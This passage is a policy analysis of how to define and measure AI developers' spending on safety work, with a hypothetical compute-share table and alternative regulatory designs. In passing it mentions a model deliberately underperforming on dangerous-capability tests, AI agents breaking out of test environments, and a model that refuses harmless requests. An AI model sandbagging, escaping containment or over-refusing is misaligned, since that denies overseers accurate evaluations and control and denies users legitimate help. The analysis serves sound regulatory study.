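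**Interpretability** appears in both ETO's definition and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. It would usually pass the trial tests because explaining a model does not directly make it more capable. People classifying the work might disagree if they looked more than a year ahead, since engineers could use the explanations to build more efficient models. Others would ask whether interpretability work makes a substantial contribution if the company never uses it in product decisions.

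Tests for dangerous abilities fit the evaluation objective, but thorough testing can create the ability it is meant to detect. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of AI research skills. The AI Futures Project suggests exposing this by training the model on AI research tasks, which could also make it better at them. The trial taxonomy would count the test as a safety activity only if the company kept the specially trained version out of its products and research, and used the result when deciding whether to release the model. A stricter classifier might exclude any test that the company also publishes as evidence of its model's capabilities.

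**Misuse filters.** A filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon has little spillover, so it would pass. But filters can use a lot of computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports on new monitoring at OpenAI. If a company added 20% to all of its computing for monitoring, monitoring would make up a sixth of the new total (20 out of 120), and the company could meet most of a 20% pledge without doing any research. The trial taxonomy therefore puts running filters under operations. Even there, a company could raise its share by using a larger and less efficient filter than it needs.

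**Protection of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Semitsu and colleagues' categories include this security, but a developer would protect its trade secrets even if its models were harmless. The trial taxonomy therefore counts only protection beyond ordinary commercial practice, such as defences against a foreign intelligence service. Someone who thinks theft by a hostile state is the greatest danger might count all protection of weights, while someone who thinks safety is about how a model behaves might count none.

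**AI that finds software flaws.** Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists defenders' use of Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws among AI's benefits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar ability as a danger. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, but tags it "Product".

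ETO excludes work that uses AI to solve problems that already exist elsewhere, such as detecting intruders in computer networks. The trial taxonomy follows this rule, except for work on finding flaws in the developer's own safeguards. Someone classifying activities who cared more about protecting hospitals and power grids than about the source of the danger could reasonably include all of this work. Training a model to find flaws would probably fail the spillover test anyway, since the skill depends on general programming ability.

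### One company's share

The example below shows how much these choices matter for a hypothetical developer with a budget like Anthropic's in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing for customers, or $6.8 billion in all. The developer's workforce of 4,000 and the amounts for each activity are invented.

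| Computing cost, $ million | Narrow definition | Trial taxonomy | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Training from human feedback | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Misuse filters | 0 | 270 | 270 |
| Protection of model weights | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Finding software flaws | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 425 | 1,000 |
| Share of all computing | 1.5% | 6.3% | 14.7% |
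| Share of staff | 3% | 7.9% | 15% |

The broad share of computing is ten times the narrow one, although the company's work is the same. The company could raise the share further, to 24%, by dividing the broad total by its research computing alone. That would be close to the AI Futures Project's minimum, but misleading, because the filters run on customers' requests and are not research.

Computing figures understate work that needs people more than chips, and the staff figures partly correct for this. Protecting model weights takes up 1% of the broad computing total, but in this example it employs 150 of the 600 people counted. A company could still inflate the staff share by giving engineers new job titles.

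A regulator could test how reliable the criteria are by having several auditors independently classify the same projects. Using language models would be cheaper, but they can't yet safely replace auditors. Semitsu and colleagues had three experts and five language models score how similar pairs of policy documents were. The experts mostly agreed with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by an average of one to two points on a scale from 0 to 5. Classifying a company's projects may be harder, because the company has a stake in the result.

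### How the taxonomy could fail

Companies would lobby hardest over how much training from human feedback counts as safety work, much as governments fought over gas and nuclear power in the EU taxonomy. If they persuaded officials to count all of it, the share in the example would rise from 6.3% to 12.9%. Separate figures for each activity would limit the damage because critics could subtract the disputed one, which they could not do if a law set only a minimum total.

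Relabelling would be harder to stop, because auditors would need records of what each chip was doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job with its cost, model, data and user. They consider basic logs too easy to cheat, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive auditors. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's computing used for capability research from 66% to 20%. An error of six percentage points would hardly matter when measuring that drop, but it could be as large as the entire share a company uses for safety.

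A list also draws effort towards the work on it, just as rewarding benchmark scores draws effort towards raising them. The six objectives are broad enough to cover many new ideas, and officials could also let companies count some unlisted research that independent experts approve. This allowance would have to be small because it would give lobbyists another way to influence what counts.

Criteria for AI would go out of date much faster than criteria for cement. The EU spent almost six years on its criteria, while Gan's scenario lasts 18 months. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search for papers in November 2023. A list weighted by the number of papers in each of their groups would have put noisy data first and given little weight to AI agents that break out of test environments. Legislators could fix the objectives in law and have officials revise the tests every six months. But a company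 could then miss a target because the definition had changed, and figures from different years would no longer be comparable.

The taxonomy offers little protection against a company that uses a good score to sell a dangerous model. Fund managers turned disclosure classes into marketing labels, and an AI developer could do the same with "25% of our computing goes to safety". Even if the statement is accurate, buyers might wrongly conclude that the product is safe. A regulator could ban the figure from product advertising, but journalists and investors would repeat it. The minimum safeguards would catch a company with no procedures, but not one whose procedures fail.

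### Three alternatives

Legislators could ban companies from using phrases such as "safe AI" or "the safest model" unless they meet a set standard. Officials could enforce this rule quickly, without auditing any computing, and it would remove the vaguest claims. But companies would soon find synonyms, and the ban would not cover precise claims that mislead, such as a high refusal score for a model that also refuses harmless requests. It would also have to apply only to advertising, because researchers cannot discuss safety without using the word.

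A duty to hold evidence for each claim would apply more widely than a taxonomy of activities, because it would also cover claims about how a model behaves. A developer that advertised "20% of our computing goes to safety research" would need a written definition, records of the work and a calculation that an investigator could repeat. A developer that promised the same share for the future would need a plan and a schedule. This duty would have made OpenAI's 2023 pledge much easier to check, without requiring officials to decide what safety research is.

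Its weakness is that two companies could truthfully support the same claim with different definitions. Legislators would also have to say what counts as adequate evidence, or companies might stop making claims, as some did in Canada. The duty would not apply to a company that says nothing about safety.

Companies could instead publish raw figures for each activity, with no official "safety" total. In the example above, the developer would report $60 million for interpretability, $500 million for training from human feedback and so on. Readers could then decide which activities to count as safety. Lobbyists would have less to gain from any one category, and the company would have no official total to advertise. Dean and Larsen designed their logs to check limits on capability research, but the logs could also supply this data.

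Officials would still have to define the categories used in the raw figures, including where interpretability ends and debugging begins. But a classification mistake would move money from one line to another without changing whether the company met a legal minimum. Few members of the public would read the figures, judging by how few German investors use ESG ratings. Researchers and journalists would publish their own totals, which would differ as ESG ratings do, but anyone could see why because every total would start from the same data.

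The raw figures and the duty to hold evidence would work well together for policing claims, and neither needs an official definition of safety work. They would not be enough to enforce a minimum share. A government that wants one would also have to define safety work or use another test, as the AI Futures Project does with publication. The government could use the raw figures to find the largest disputed categories, then measure spillover in those before choosing a percentage.
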